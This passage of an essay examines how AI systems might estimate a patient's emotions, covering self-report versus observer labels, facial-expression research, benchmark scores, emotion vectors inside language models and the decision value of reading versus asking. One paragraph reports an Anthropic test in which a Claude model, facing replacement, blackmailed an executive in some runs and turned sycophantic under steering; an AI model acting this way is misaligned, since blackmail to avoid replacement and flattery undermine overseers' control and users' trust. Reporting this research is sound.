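- **What the situation was meant to cause.** A researcher shows someone a snake and labels the recording "fear". The label is wrong for anyone who likes snakes.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that what researchers call accuracy is always agreement between human judgements, because no independent measure of emotion exists. But these judgements are not equally good for every purpose. The four-step argument is about what the patient feels, so her own report, despite its faults, is the label to test against. An observer's opinion matters only as far as it helps predict her report.

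A system can look good or useless depending on this choice. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained a neural network on observers' ratings of speech from part of a 237-hour podcast collection, then tested it on two other collections whose speakers had also rated themselves. In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes at a time and rated their feelings immediately afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and rated themselves later while watching the recordings. The scores below are concordance correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

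| Recordings | Scale | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE (not acted) | Arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE (not acted) | Valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | Arousal | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | Valence | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On the unacted recordings, the system predicted fairly well how agitated a speaker would sound to other people, but it could not predict how agitated the speaker felt. The observers' arousal ratings did not agree with the speakers' either (−0.04), so a system that copied the observers perfectly would have been just as wrong. A hospital that tested its assistant only against the judgement of listening nurses would not detect this failure.

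The actors' recordings gave much better results, but those results are a poor guide to what to expect on a ward, because actors try to make feelings audible. These actors also rated themselves while watching the recordings, so they were partly judging themselves as an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues think this probably explains some of the agreement.

They also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each passage mattered personally to the speaker. Where it mattered most, the same model's estimates of valence from the transcripts agreed with the speakers' own at 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. Where it mattered little, agreement in MuSE was close to zero. A biopsy matters a great deal to the person having it, so the assistant might do better with her than the averages suggest. But the researchers checked only a tenth of the model's importance ratings by hand. Valence also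 does not distinguish fear from anger, and the researchers did not repeat this analysis for arousal because its scores were too unreliable.

### Whether expressions reveal emotions

Ekman is the best-known defender of the view that a few basic emotions each have their own facial expression, which evolved as a signal and which people everywhere make and recognise. On this view, people may learn from their culture to hide or exaggerate an expression, but they do not learn the expression itself. If this is right, the engineers' task is mainly technical, because they need to detect the expression and allow for people hiding or exaggerating it.

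Much of the support comes from posed faces. Adults shown what may be the most standard set of photographs of six emotions give the expected label about 80% of the time, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. In a 1972 study, Ekman read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with the West, and asked them to show the face they would make in each situation. American students then chose from six emotion words to label each face. They picked the intended word for 73% of the happy faces and 68% of the sad ones, but only 18% of the frightened ones, about the rate expected from guessing.

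Barrett and colleagues have two objections to this kind of evidence. One is that some of the agreement comes from giving people a list of words to choose from. When researchers let speakers of several languages describe faces freely, no face got its expected label even half the time. The other is that recognising a pose shows only that people share an idea of what fear looks like, not that frightened people make that face. Poses also vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors who worked from detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency.

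A better test is to look at people's faces when they actually feel something. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 76 studies with 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. For anger, Barrett gives about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and the figure is about 35% in Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, which also counts people who make only part of a scowl. By either figure, someone who relies on scowls to recognize anger will miss most of it.

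How often a scowl means anger matters more to a machine than how often angry people scowl, because the machine sees the scowl and has to infer the anger. Nobody has a good general figure. Most studies do not report how often people scowl when they are not angry, and the answer would change with the situation. Suppose people scowl in 25% of their angry moments and in 5% of all others, perhaps because they are concentrating. In an office where people are angry in 40 of 1,000 moments, there will be 10 angry scowls and 48 others, so about one scowl in six means anger. In a quarrel where they are angry in 500 of 1,000 moments, there will be 125 angry scowls and 25 others, so the same scowl means anger five times in six.

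Smiles are also an unreliable guide to happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Later work has not changed the figures much, but it has sharpened the disagreement about what they mean. Durán and Fernández-Dols (*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, 2021) found that the full predicted expression accompanied its emotion 13% of the time on average, or 23% when they included partial expressions. The strength of the emotion correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted signals. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (*Emotions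 do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, 2023) used the same numbers to argue the opposite. They point out that the association is larger than 76% of the effects reported by meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

Both sides are right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in a field where most effects are small, and it is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But it also means that the strength of a feeling accounts for about 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression, which is far too little to diagnose a patient. Barrett's side therefore has the stronger argument about hospitals, which need a diagnosis.

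Other defenders have revised the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and say that the signal may lie in the voice, gaze, posture or touch, and in how these change over time. This makes the theory more believable but harder to apply, because a photograph would not capture most of the evidence.

Cowen's video study, which Keltner co-wrote, is the strongest recent evidence on the defenders' side. The researchers recorded 45,231 facial reactions and tried to predict from them what viewers said they felt. When they averaged the reactions of everyone in a country who had watched a video, their predictions correlated with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With one person's reaction, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14. Averaging helps because it removes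 individual quirks. But the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, which patients do not usually do. Even the lower figures are for predicting the average viewer's feeling, not that of the person in the recording.

According to a review on the LessWrong forum, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Barrett and Ekman directly disagree much less than they think. That seems fair for engineering purposes. Ekman could be right that evolution gave people a facial expression for fear, and a machine could still fail to detect fear because frightened people seldom make that expression.

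### How well current systems score

Even the newest general models often misread emotion in faces. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that accept images on 11,072 photographs from four standard collections, having them choose from a list of emotions. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.55%, while guessing would score about 13%. The best score was 79% on RAF-DB but only about 51% on AffectNet and 48% on SFEW 2.0.

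Scores varied even more between emotions. Most models scored above 80% on happiness, but none reached 43% on fear or 21% on contempt. This pattern is a problem for hospitals, which need to find frightened patients more than happy ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23% overall, mostly because it answered "neutral" when a picture was blurry. That is dangerous because staff will take "neutral" to mean that the system found nothing wrong, so "cannot tell" would be a better answer.

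Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model specifically for the task, and it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) also finds that general models do worse than specialised ones on video. Emotion-LLaMA, a language model adapted to recognise emotion, scored 59% on the video collection DFEW without training on it and 77% after training on it. A hospital should expect a score nearer 59% unless it collects and labels recordings of its own patients to train the model on.

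Newer models will probably score higher on all these collections. But the labels come from annotators, so even a perfect score would show only that a model labels faces as annotators do. The voice results in MuSE show that matching annotators' labels can reveal little about what the person feels.

### Whom the systems misread

Cultural differences in expression are the best studied. In Cowen's recordings, people in Japan expressed many emotions, including joy and disgust, much less intensely than people in North America and Europe. A model fitted to one country predicted feelings less well in another, but did much better once the researchers measured each face against what was usual in its own country. An assistant trained on American patients might therefore mistake a frightened Japanese patient for a calm one, but a fairly simple adjustment for country might fix much of the error. The Japanese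 sample had only 61 people, so the size of that adjustment is uncertain.

In some other cultures, the same face may mean something different. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpret the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat. When they wrote their review, they found no studies that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Claims for and against universal expressions therefore rest mostly on how people in these societies label photographs.

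Age also affects how people express emotion. Of 19 facial configurations that researchers have proposed for infants' negative emotions, only three match those proposed for adults, so a system that learned from adults is unlikely to read a baby's negative emotions correctly. Preschool children can already hide what they feel. In one experiment, children who unwrapped a broken pair of sunglasses smiled and thanked the adult who had given it to them, while their slumped shoulders and lowered eyes suggested disappointment. Visually impaired children behaved in the same way. A system that looked only at the children's mouths would have wrongly inferred that they were pleased.

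A camera may capture less detail in dark skin under a hospital ward's lighting, and a model that labels unclear faces "neutral" will then overlook more distress among dark-skinned patients. Annotators can also introduce bias. If they tend to see anger in the faces of one group, a system trained on their labels will learn the same tendency, and its errors will match the labels of similar annotators and be scored as correct in testing.

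The usual evidence may not apply to people with disabilities, because the 22% figure comes from studies of healthy adults. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and a stroke can paralyse half of it, whatever the person feels. Some autistic people speak in a flat voice or avoid eye contact when nothing is wrong. A hospital would need to test how well its system reads autistic patients, whereas psychologists often test how well autistic people read other people's eyes.

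An overall score can hide such failures. Suppose a system is right about 60% of 950 patients but only 20% of another 50 whose illness affects their faces. Its overall accuracy is 58%, which wouldn't reveal the problem on its own. The hospital has to test each group separately, comparing the system's readings with what the patients say they feel.

### How well people do it

A machine that reads emotions imperfectly can still be useful if people are also poor at it. The psychologist William Ickes developed a test of what he called *empathic accuracy*. Two people talk while a camera records them. One then watches the recording and writes down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. The other watches it too and guesses what those thoughts and feelings were. According to *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges give each guess 2 points if it has essentially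 the same content as the original, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different, then calculate the percentage of possible points earned. Judges always compare the guesses with the person's own report. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* explains that this is more or less necessary because thoughts and feelings are subjective.

In that study of couples, the men earned on average about 20% of the possible points for guessing their partners' thoughts. They knew their partners well and could hear every word, so there is little reason to expect a nurse to do much better with a patient she has just met. This percentage is not comparable with a machine's score on photographs, because guessing what someone is thinking is much harder than picking one of seven labels. A fair comparison would give people and software the same recordings and check both against the same self-reports.

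People's weakness at this task is a weaker argument for machine empathy than it may seem. Software that sees only a face has no words to go on, and one paper on these tests is titled *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*. A nurse who guesses wrong can also notice the patient's puzzled reply and try again. Some researchers now prefer the term "inferential accuracy" because the skill can be used without empathy. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* gives the example of a poker player who uses it to take an opponent's money.

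### What a designer may infer from a face

Barrett and colleagues advise technology companies to say that their products detect facial movements, not emotions. That is also a good rule for the software's output. Software can detect from video that a patient's brow has been lowered for 20 seconds, and a nurse can decide what that means. Reporting that the patient is angry would be a guess, because it depends on facts the camera doesn't capture.

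A face can provide some evidence of what a person feels. A grimace may raise the probability of pain enough to justify a minor response, such as asking the person about it, but it cannot justify a consequential or intrusive one, such as recording in their file that they are anxious. The absence of a grimace is even weaker evidence, since most emotional episodes occur without the predicted facial expression.

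Emotional signs are better evidence about groups than about individuals. If 200 patients watch a video about biopsies and their faces change at the same point, the hospital has good reason to review that part of the video, even though it cannot tell what any one patient felt. Group evidence suits the second use of emotional signs in Balkenius and colleagues' design, where a system learns from many reactions which way of acting is best.

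To read a single patient's emotions, the system needs the surroundings as well as the face. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, combined the results of experiments in which people judged faces, bodies and scenes separately and together. Adding a cue that showed the same emotion raised agreement with the expected label by 12.6% on average, while adding one that showed a different emotion lowered it by 29.1%. Faces seemed to have more influence than context, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how clear each cue was. They warn that published studies may exaggerate the effects. In one experiment they describe, people could not tell from a tennis player's face whether the player had just won or lost a point, but they could when they also saw the body.

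These results concern what observers perceive, and observers can be wrong even when they have the whole scene. Context helps an assistant judge what the patient actually feels only if it includes facts relevant to her feelings. For the biopsy assistant, those facts include that the procedure is tomorrow, that she has had a cold all week, and how her voice sounded on Monday, when she was only booking the appointment. If her voice shook then too, the assistant can infer very little from the shaking about how she feels tonight.

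## Reading emotion from words and circumstances

Even without a camera or microphone, the biopsy assistant could have a lot of information about its patient. Her biopsy is in the morning, her mother died of breast cancer, and she has asked twice how long the results will take. A friend who heard these facts over the phone would guess that she was frightened.

The friend would be relying on appraisal, the link between a feeling and its cause. According to appraisal theory, people's emotions depend on how they evaluate an event given what they wanted, what they expected and whether they think they can cope. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) gives the example of a poor exam result, which may sadden a student who takes it as proof of failure but make another determined to improve. Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing Emotion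 Concepts within a Bayesian Model of Theory of Mind*, argue that people attribute specific emotions to others by working out how an event bears on the other person's goals, beliefs, moral values and costs. An observer who can't tell from an agitated voice whether someone is afraid or angry can sometimes tell by knowing the cause.

*Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) measured this kind of reasoning with a gambling game. In the study, 100 people saw stick figures who each spun a wheel with three possible prizes, and rated how strongly each figure felt eight emotions, such as happiness and disappointment. The ratings depended mostly on how much the figure won and how that compared with the wheel's average prize, and falling short of the average mattered more than exceeding it by the same amount. The researchers later pooled data from 690 people. Their equation for happiness implies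 that, on a nine-point scale, a figure who wins $60 will seem about 0.4 points happier if the wheel's average prize is $40 than if it is $60, and about 1.0 point less happy if it is $80 than if it is $60.

People can also infer an event from the emotion that followed it. Another 122 people saw how a figure felt but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. Ong and colleagues predicted these judgements from the first group's ratings using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.81.

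### Combining a situation with an expression

An observer usually has both a situation and an expression to go on, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them:

P(emotion | situation, expression) ∝ P(expression | emotion) × P(emotion | situation)

The last term is how likely the emotion is given what happened, before anyone looks at the person's face. The term before it is how often people who feel that emotion show this expression. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the two terms for each possible emotion and scales the products to add up to 1.

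Suppose a patient opens the letter with her biopsy result and starts to cry. For simplicity, assume she is either distressed or relieved, and that 60% of distressed people and 15% of relieved people cry on such occasions. Someone who saw only her face, and had thought the two feelings equally likely, would put the chance of distress at 80%. But the letter says the lump is benign, and 95% of people who get that news are relieved.

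| | Distressed | Relieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the feeling, given a benign result | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of crying, given the feeling | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.030 | 0.1425 |
| Chance of the feeling, given both | 17% | 83% |

The tears raise the probability of distress from 5% to 17%, but the letter outweighs them. If the letter had said that the lump was malignant, and 95% of people were distressed by such news, the same tears would have raised the probability from 95% to almost 99%.

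The formula also applies to blurred or ambiguous faces. If both kinds of people would produce such a face equally often, it cancels out and the estimate from the situation doesn't change. A system that answers "neutral" in such a case, as GPT-5 often did with blurry photographs, ignores that estimate.

People seem to combine evidence in roughly this way. Ong and colleagues showed 465 people a prize, a computer-generated face, or both, with prizes and faces paired at random so that some big winners scowled. For the pairs, the formula's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the face alone and 0.69 from the prize alone. When spoken reactions such as "awesome" and "yikes" replaced the faces, the formula again did best, but only slightly better than the prize alone (0.73 against 0.67). These results don't show that people read emotions accurately,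 because they were rating a stick figure, which has no real feelings to compare with the ratings.

For real people, the answer is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it. How likely a feeling is in a given situation is easy to misjudge, because it depends on what the person wanted. A woman who has been in pain for a year may be distressed by a benign test result because she still does not know what is wrong with her.

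The formula also assumes that the situation affects the expression only through the emotion, which is often false. A frightened patient may smile because her children are in the room, and the victorious judo fighters smiled more when they were interacting with the audience. The observer then needs to know how often people with that feeling show that expression *in that situation*, which is much harder to estimate. The spoken reaction "dang" shows the same problem. People rated happiness at only 2.66 on the nine-point scale when they saw just the word, and at 8.18 when they saw just one large prize. Adding a word that usually expresses disappointment should have lowered the rating for the prize, but people who saw both gave 8.75. Ong and colleagues suspect that some of them took the word as sarcasm or exaggeration.

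### How a language model does this

Nobody programs this formula into a language model, and most models have no separate component for emotion. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, explains why this probably teaches the model about emotions. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that keeps track of emotions will predict the text better.

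If a woman in a story reads that her lump is benign, bursts into tears and phones her sister, a model trained on millions of stories will predict that the next sentence mentions relief. If "benign" is changed to "malignant", it will predict grief or fear. The model has in effect appraised the event, whether or not its calculations resemble Bayes' rule. After developers train it further to answer as an assistant, it can apply what it learned from stories to the person typing.

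This gives language models an advantage over systems that read only faces, because people describe their circumstances in words. But a model can use only the information it is given. If the patient does not mention her mother's death and it is not in her file, the assistant cannot take it into account.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five multiple-choice tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times. They averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

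| Test | What it asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | What someone probably feels, or what caused it | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone feels | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | What someone in a bad situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | What to think when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | How to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

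Only the first two tests measure the ability to read emotion. A typical question describes Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor is leaving, and asks whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models scored 18 percentage points higher than people on both tests, and their lead was larger on the three tests about what to do or think.

These are good results, and newer models probably do better. But the test's designers based the answer key on appraisal theory, which assigns relief to situations like Alfonso's, so "relief" is counted as correct. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what psychologists expect people to feel, which is useful knowledge. Because Alfonso is fictional, he can't correct the answer by explaining, for example, that he had grown fond of the man. He also has no reason to hide his feelings, and the question contains everything relevant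 about him.

The models may also have seen some questions during training, since complete item lists for three of the tests are available online. That is unlikely to fully explain their scores, because they also beat people by 30 points on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright and harder to find. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios, and people who compared these with the originals found no close match for 88% of them. On average, 467 people found the new tests as hard as the old ones, but there were large differences between tests. People scored 93% on the new version of STEM, against 69% on the original, and only 47% on the new version of the emotion-blends test, against 68%. The 47% could mean that the new questions were harder or that some of ChatGPT-4's own answers were wrong.

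Another way to avoid old questions is to generate new ones systematically. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) does this with a causal template that links what happened, how a character appraised it, what the character felt and, in some experiments, a picture of the character's face. A tester can then vary one of these and see whether the model's answer changes as it should, though the characters are still fictional.

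The test results also may not hold across cultures. Psychologists developed all five of Schlegel's tests in Australia and Switzerland, and the models learned mostly from Western writing. If the tests and the training text reflect the same assumption about how people react to criticism from a boss, a model that makes this assumption will score well but may misjudge an employee in Japan or Nigeria.

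### Comparing a model's reading with what people said they felt

Scores fell sharply in two studies that used the writer's own account as the correct answer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users in the United States submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five language models and several human readers then labelled the same posts.

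Averaged over the categories, the models found 50% of the emotions that the writers had marked. Readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race found 29%, and readers who differed in at least two of these found 24%. But only 38% of the models' labels were right, about the same as for the human readers, so a hospital that acted on every such label would be wrong more often than right. All of the readers did badly on relief, the emotion that the benign letter would call for.

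The writers labelled what they thought their posts expressed, sometimes months later, which may differ from what they felt as they typed. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) got closer to the moment of writing by using about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, as in "I feel panicked". They deleted the emotion word from each post and asked 14 models to supply it.

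Without examples to learn from, no model supplied the exact word more than 32% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers. Exact matching counts "thankful" as wrong when the writer put "grateful", so the researchers also reduced each word to a profile of eight basic emotions and two sentiments, which treats "angry" and "furious" as the same. GPT-4o's best score on that measure was only 44%. Asking models to reason step by step did not help and usually made them worse, and giving GPT-4o about 1,000 more words of each post made no difference.

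The models often chose a milder word than the writer did, such as "afraid" for "terrified", and they used "anxious" and "overwhelmed" for many feelings that people described with more varied words. These errors would matter in a hospital, where a nurse who has time to see only one patient needs to know which one is terrified.

Three experts on emotion then looked at 213 posts where GPT-4o and the writer disagreed, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. The experts were unanimous on only 36% of the posts, so probably several words often suit a post and an outsider cannot tell which is right. If so, expert approval is a poor check on a model's reading, just as observers' ratings were on how agitated speakers felt. A less likely explanation is that the model may sometimes have understood the feeling better than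 the person who had it.

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. But some of the errors come from the posts, which may not contain enough information to show what the writer felt. A better model can't supply the missing information, though a model in conversation can ask for it. The Reddit posts also come only from people who named their feelings. The biopsy patient, who says "I'm fine", would either be missing from the collection or be included with "fine" as the correct answer.

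*AttuneBench* (2026) comes closer to her case. People hold multi-turn conversations with a language model and annotate each turn, and other models then try to match the annotations. Because the annotations are separate from the messages, they can record a feeling the person kept out of the conversation. The benchmark also tests whether the models that read emotions well are the ones that choose the responses people prefer. By contrast, *HEART* (2026) compares people and models in emotional-support conversations, mostly on how empathetic their replies seem to judges.

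### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for emotions in a model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the numbers the model produced while processing the stories about it, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result, called an *emotion vector*, is a direction in the space of possible numbers. The more the model's state points in the direction for "afraid", the more active that vector is.

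These vectors respond to circumstances as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel really great because they have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and their pain is gone. The "terrified" vector is fairly inactive when the dose is 1,000 milligrams, but it becomes much more active in the later layers when the dose is a dangerous 8,000, although the rest of the message is identical. The model has combined the number with its knowledge of the drug. The user is not terrified, and the vector here reflects the model's assessment of the situation, so a hospital could not treat it as a direct measurement of what a patient feels.

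The model distinguishes the user's emotions from those of the assistant character it plays. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that a good assistant would answer in a different mood from the user's, such as one from someone who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The pattern of active vectors at the end of the user's message was almost uncorrelated (0.11) with the pattern just before the reply. Further tests with two-person dialogues found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other person. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the same directions appeared when the speakers had ordinary names.

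The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no sign that the model keeps a running record of anyone's mood. When the text returns to a person described earlier as calm, the "calm" vector becomes active again, which suggests that the model retrieves the emotion when it becomes relevant.

They also searched for feelings that a character does not show. They trained a classifier on the model's internal states during dialogues in which, for example, someone conceals an emotion. It picked the right one of 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A similar detector might fail in the same way on a patient who is hiding her fear.

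Other studies find similar structure in other models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can use a model's internal states to distinguish pairs of emotions, and that the arrangement of those states helps show when a classification is uncertain. A hospital could use this uncertainty signal to make its system answer "cannot tell". *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that classifiers trained on artificial text also worked well on real text.

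A representation might exist without affecting anything, so researchers also change it and see what happens. One method, called *steering*, adds an emotion vector to the model's internal state while it runs. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, steering shifted the emotion in texts in several languages, though less in Hindi than in German. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the Chinese model Qwen towards an emotion also activated Chinese words. An emotion vector may therefore represent more than the emotion it is named after. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) identified internal features that influence which emotion a model attributes to a text, and its method improved the model's recognition scores.

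Steering can also change what a model does. In one of Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly along the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and steering it equally along the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The effects on ordinary conversation were less dramatic but are more relevant here. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences work. When steered strongly along the "loving" vector, it called the paintings "a profound gift". Across a set of such tests, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher.

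These experiments mainly show that a model's representations of the assistant character's own emotions affect its behaviour. The four-step argument depends on the model's estimate of the *user's* emotion affecting what it does. To test that, an experimenter would have to raise only the model's estimate of the patient's fear and see whether the assistant stops listing risks. Changing that estimate alone may be hard, because the directions for the other person's emotions also seem to contain some of the speaker's likely reaction to them.

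## Choosing an action once the state has been estimated

An estimate of how a patient feels is useful to the assistant only if it could change what the assistant does. How useful it is depends on how accurate it is and what is at stake.

### What a reading is worth

Suppose that on the evening before a biopsy, 80% of patients are calm and 20% are frightened. The assistant can give a brief summary of the risks or a slow explanation with pauses for questions. Calm patients somewhat prefer the summary, but the summary is a bad choice for frightened patients. The scores below are illustrative, and the last column weights each score by how common that kind of patient is.

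| | Calm (80%) | Frightened (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief summary | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Slow explanation | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |

An assistant that knows nothing about the individual patient should therefore give everyone the slow explanation. If it could always tell who was frightened, it would give the summary to the calm patients and the slow explanation to the others, and average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. This is 3.2 points more per patient than giving everyone the slow explanation, so 3.2 points is the most any emotion reader could add here.

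If the assistant has an emotion reader with a detection rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, then out of 100 patients it flags 15 of the 20 frightened ones and 16 of the 80 calm ones. All 31 get the slow explanation. The other 64 calm patients get the summary they prefer, but the 5 frightened patients the reader missed get the summary too. The average score is 7.56, so the reader adds 1.16 points per patient, about a third of what perfect knowledge would add.

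A weaker reader, with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, does not improve the assistant's choices, even though it flags frightened patients more often than calm ones. Of the 58 patients it does not flag, 10 are frightened, or 17%. Switching a patient from the slow explanation to the summary gains 4 points if she is calm and loses 28 if she is frightened, so it helps on average only when the chance that she is frightened is below 4/32, or 12.5%. The assistant should therefore give the slow explanation to the unflagged patients too, as it would have done without the reader. If it followed the reader's flags anyway, it would average 5.52, which is worse than ignoring them.

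Accuracy alone is a poor guide here. The better reader is right about 79 patients in 100. A program that labeled every patient calm would be right about 80 of them, and an assistant that acted on its labels would average 4.

### Asking instead of reading

The assistant could also ask the patient whether she is worried. Suppose that 90% of frightened patients admit it, that 5% of calm ones give an answer that sounds frightened, and that we deduct half a point for the time and annoyance of asking. Acting on the answers gives an average score of 8.88, or 8.38 after the deduction, which is higher than the reader's 7.56.

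This is a problem for step 4 of the argument for machine empathy, which concludes that AI systems need to read the signs. The earlier steps show at most that the assistant needs to know how the patient feels. Asking is the better way to find out when the question takes little effort and people answer it honestly. Once the assistant has asked, the voice analysis may not be worth keeping. If the answer and the voice analysis err independently, a patient who says she is calm but whose voice is flagged has only a 9% chance of being frightened. That is below the 12.5% threshold, so the assistant should still give her the summary.

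The result depends on how candid people are. If only 60% of frightened patients admit their fear, asking averages 6.7, which is lower than the voice reader's average. Using both is better still, at 7.77, because a patient who says "I'm fine" in a voice that raises a flag now has a 28% chance of being frightened, and the assistant should slow down for her. But this argument for listening to her tone assumes that she is likely to hide her fear in words and unlikely to hide it in her voice, and someone who is good at one may well be good at the other.

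People do hide such things, even from those closest to them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed. According to her mother, neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew how serious it was. But she had written about it for months to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which she used as a therapist named Harry. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many people feel they cannot turn to others without being a burden, and that a chatbot is free, always available and nonjudgmental.

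Her death is good evidence that asking can fail, but much weaker evidence for emotion recognition, because she told the chatbot plainly what she was going through and nobody needed to infer it from her voice or face. The case also suggests that how open people are depends on who is asking. Some patients may tell a program things they would keep from a nurse, and the hospital's assistant would then be better placed to ask than the staff.

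Asking can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. A baby or a heavily sedated patient cannot answer, and some people cannot put their feelings into words. Asking may also change the person's state, since a calm patient who hears "are you frightened?" may start to wonder whether she should be. Each repetition adds to the burden of being asked. In the example, using the reader is better than asking once that burden exceeds 1.32 points, which it might for a patient whom five members of staff have already asked.

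### Fixed rules

The simplest way to connect a reading to an action is a rule such as "if the chance of fear is above 12.5%, give the slow explanation". A hospital can inspect such a rule, test it before use, and check afterwards whether the software followed it. If the rule turns out to be bad, it is clear who wrote it. Asaro wanted the same from machines that enforce a policy.

However, a threshold suits only the choice it was calculated for. If the brief summary only annoyed frightened patients, scoring 4 with them instead of −20, the threshold would be 50%. Calling a nurse away from another patient would need a different threshold. An emotion reader should therefore give the assistant a probability. An emotion reader that gives only the word "frightened" has already applied a threshold, usually one that an engineer chose without knowing how the result would be used.

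Rules also have the kind of exceptions that McDowell and Dancy had in mind. For example, a patient who thinks she will have no anaesthetic needs to be told in one sentence that she will, and a slow explanation that leaves the anaesthetic until the end will make her evening worse.

### Planning with the person's beliefs

A planner can handle such cases by searching each time for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. An ordinary planner has one description of the world. Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, use *epistemic* planning, which also represents what each person believes, including false beliefs and beliefs about other people's beliefs.

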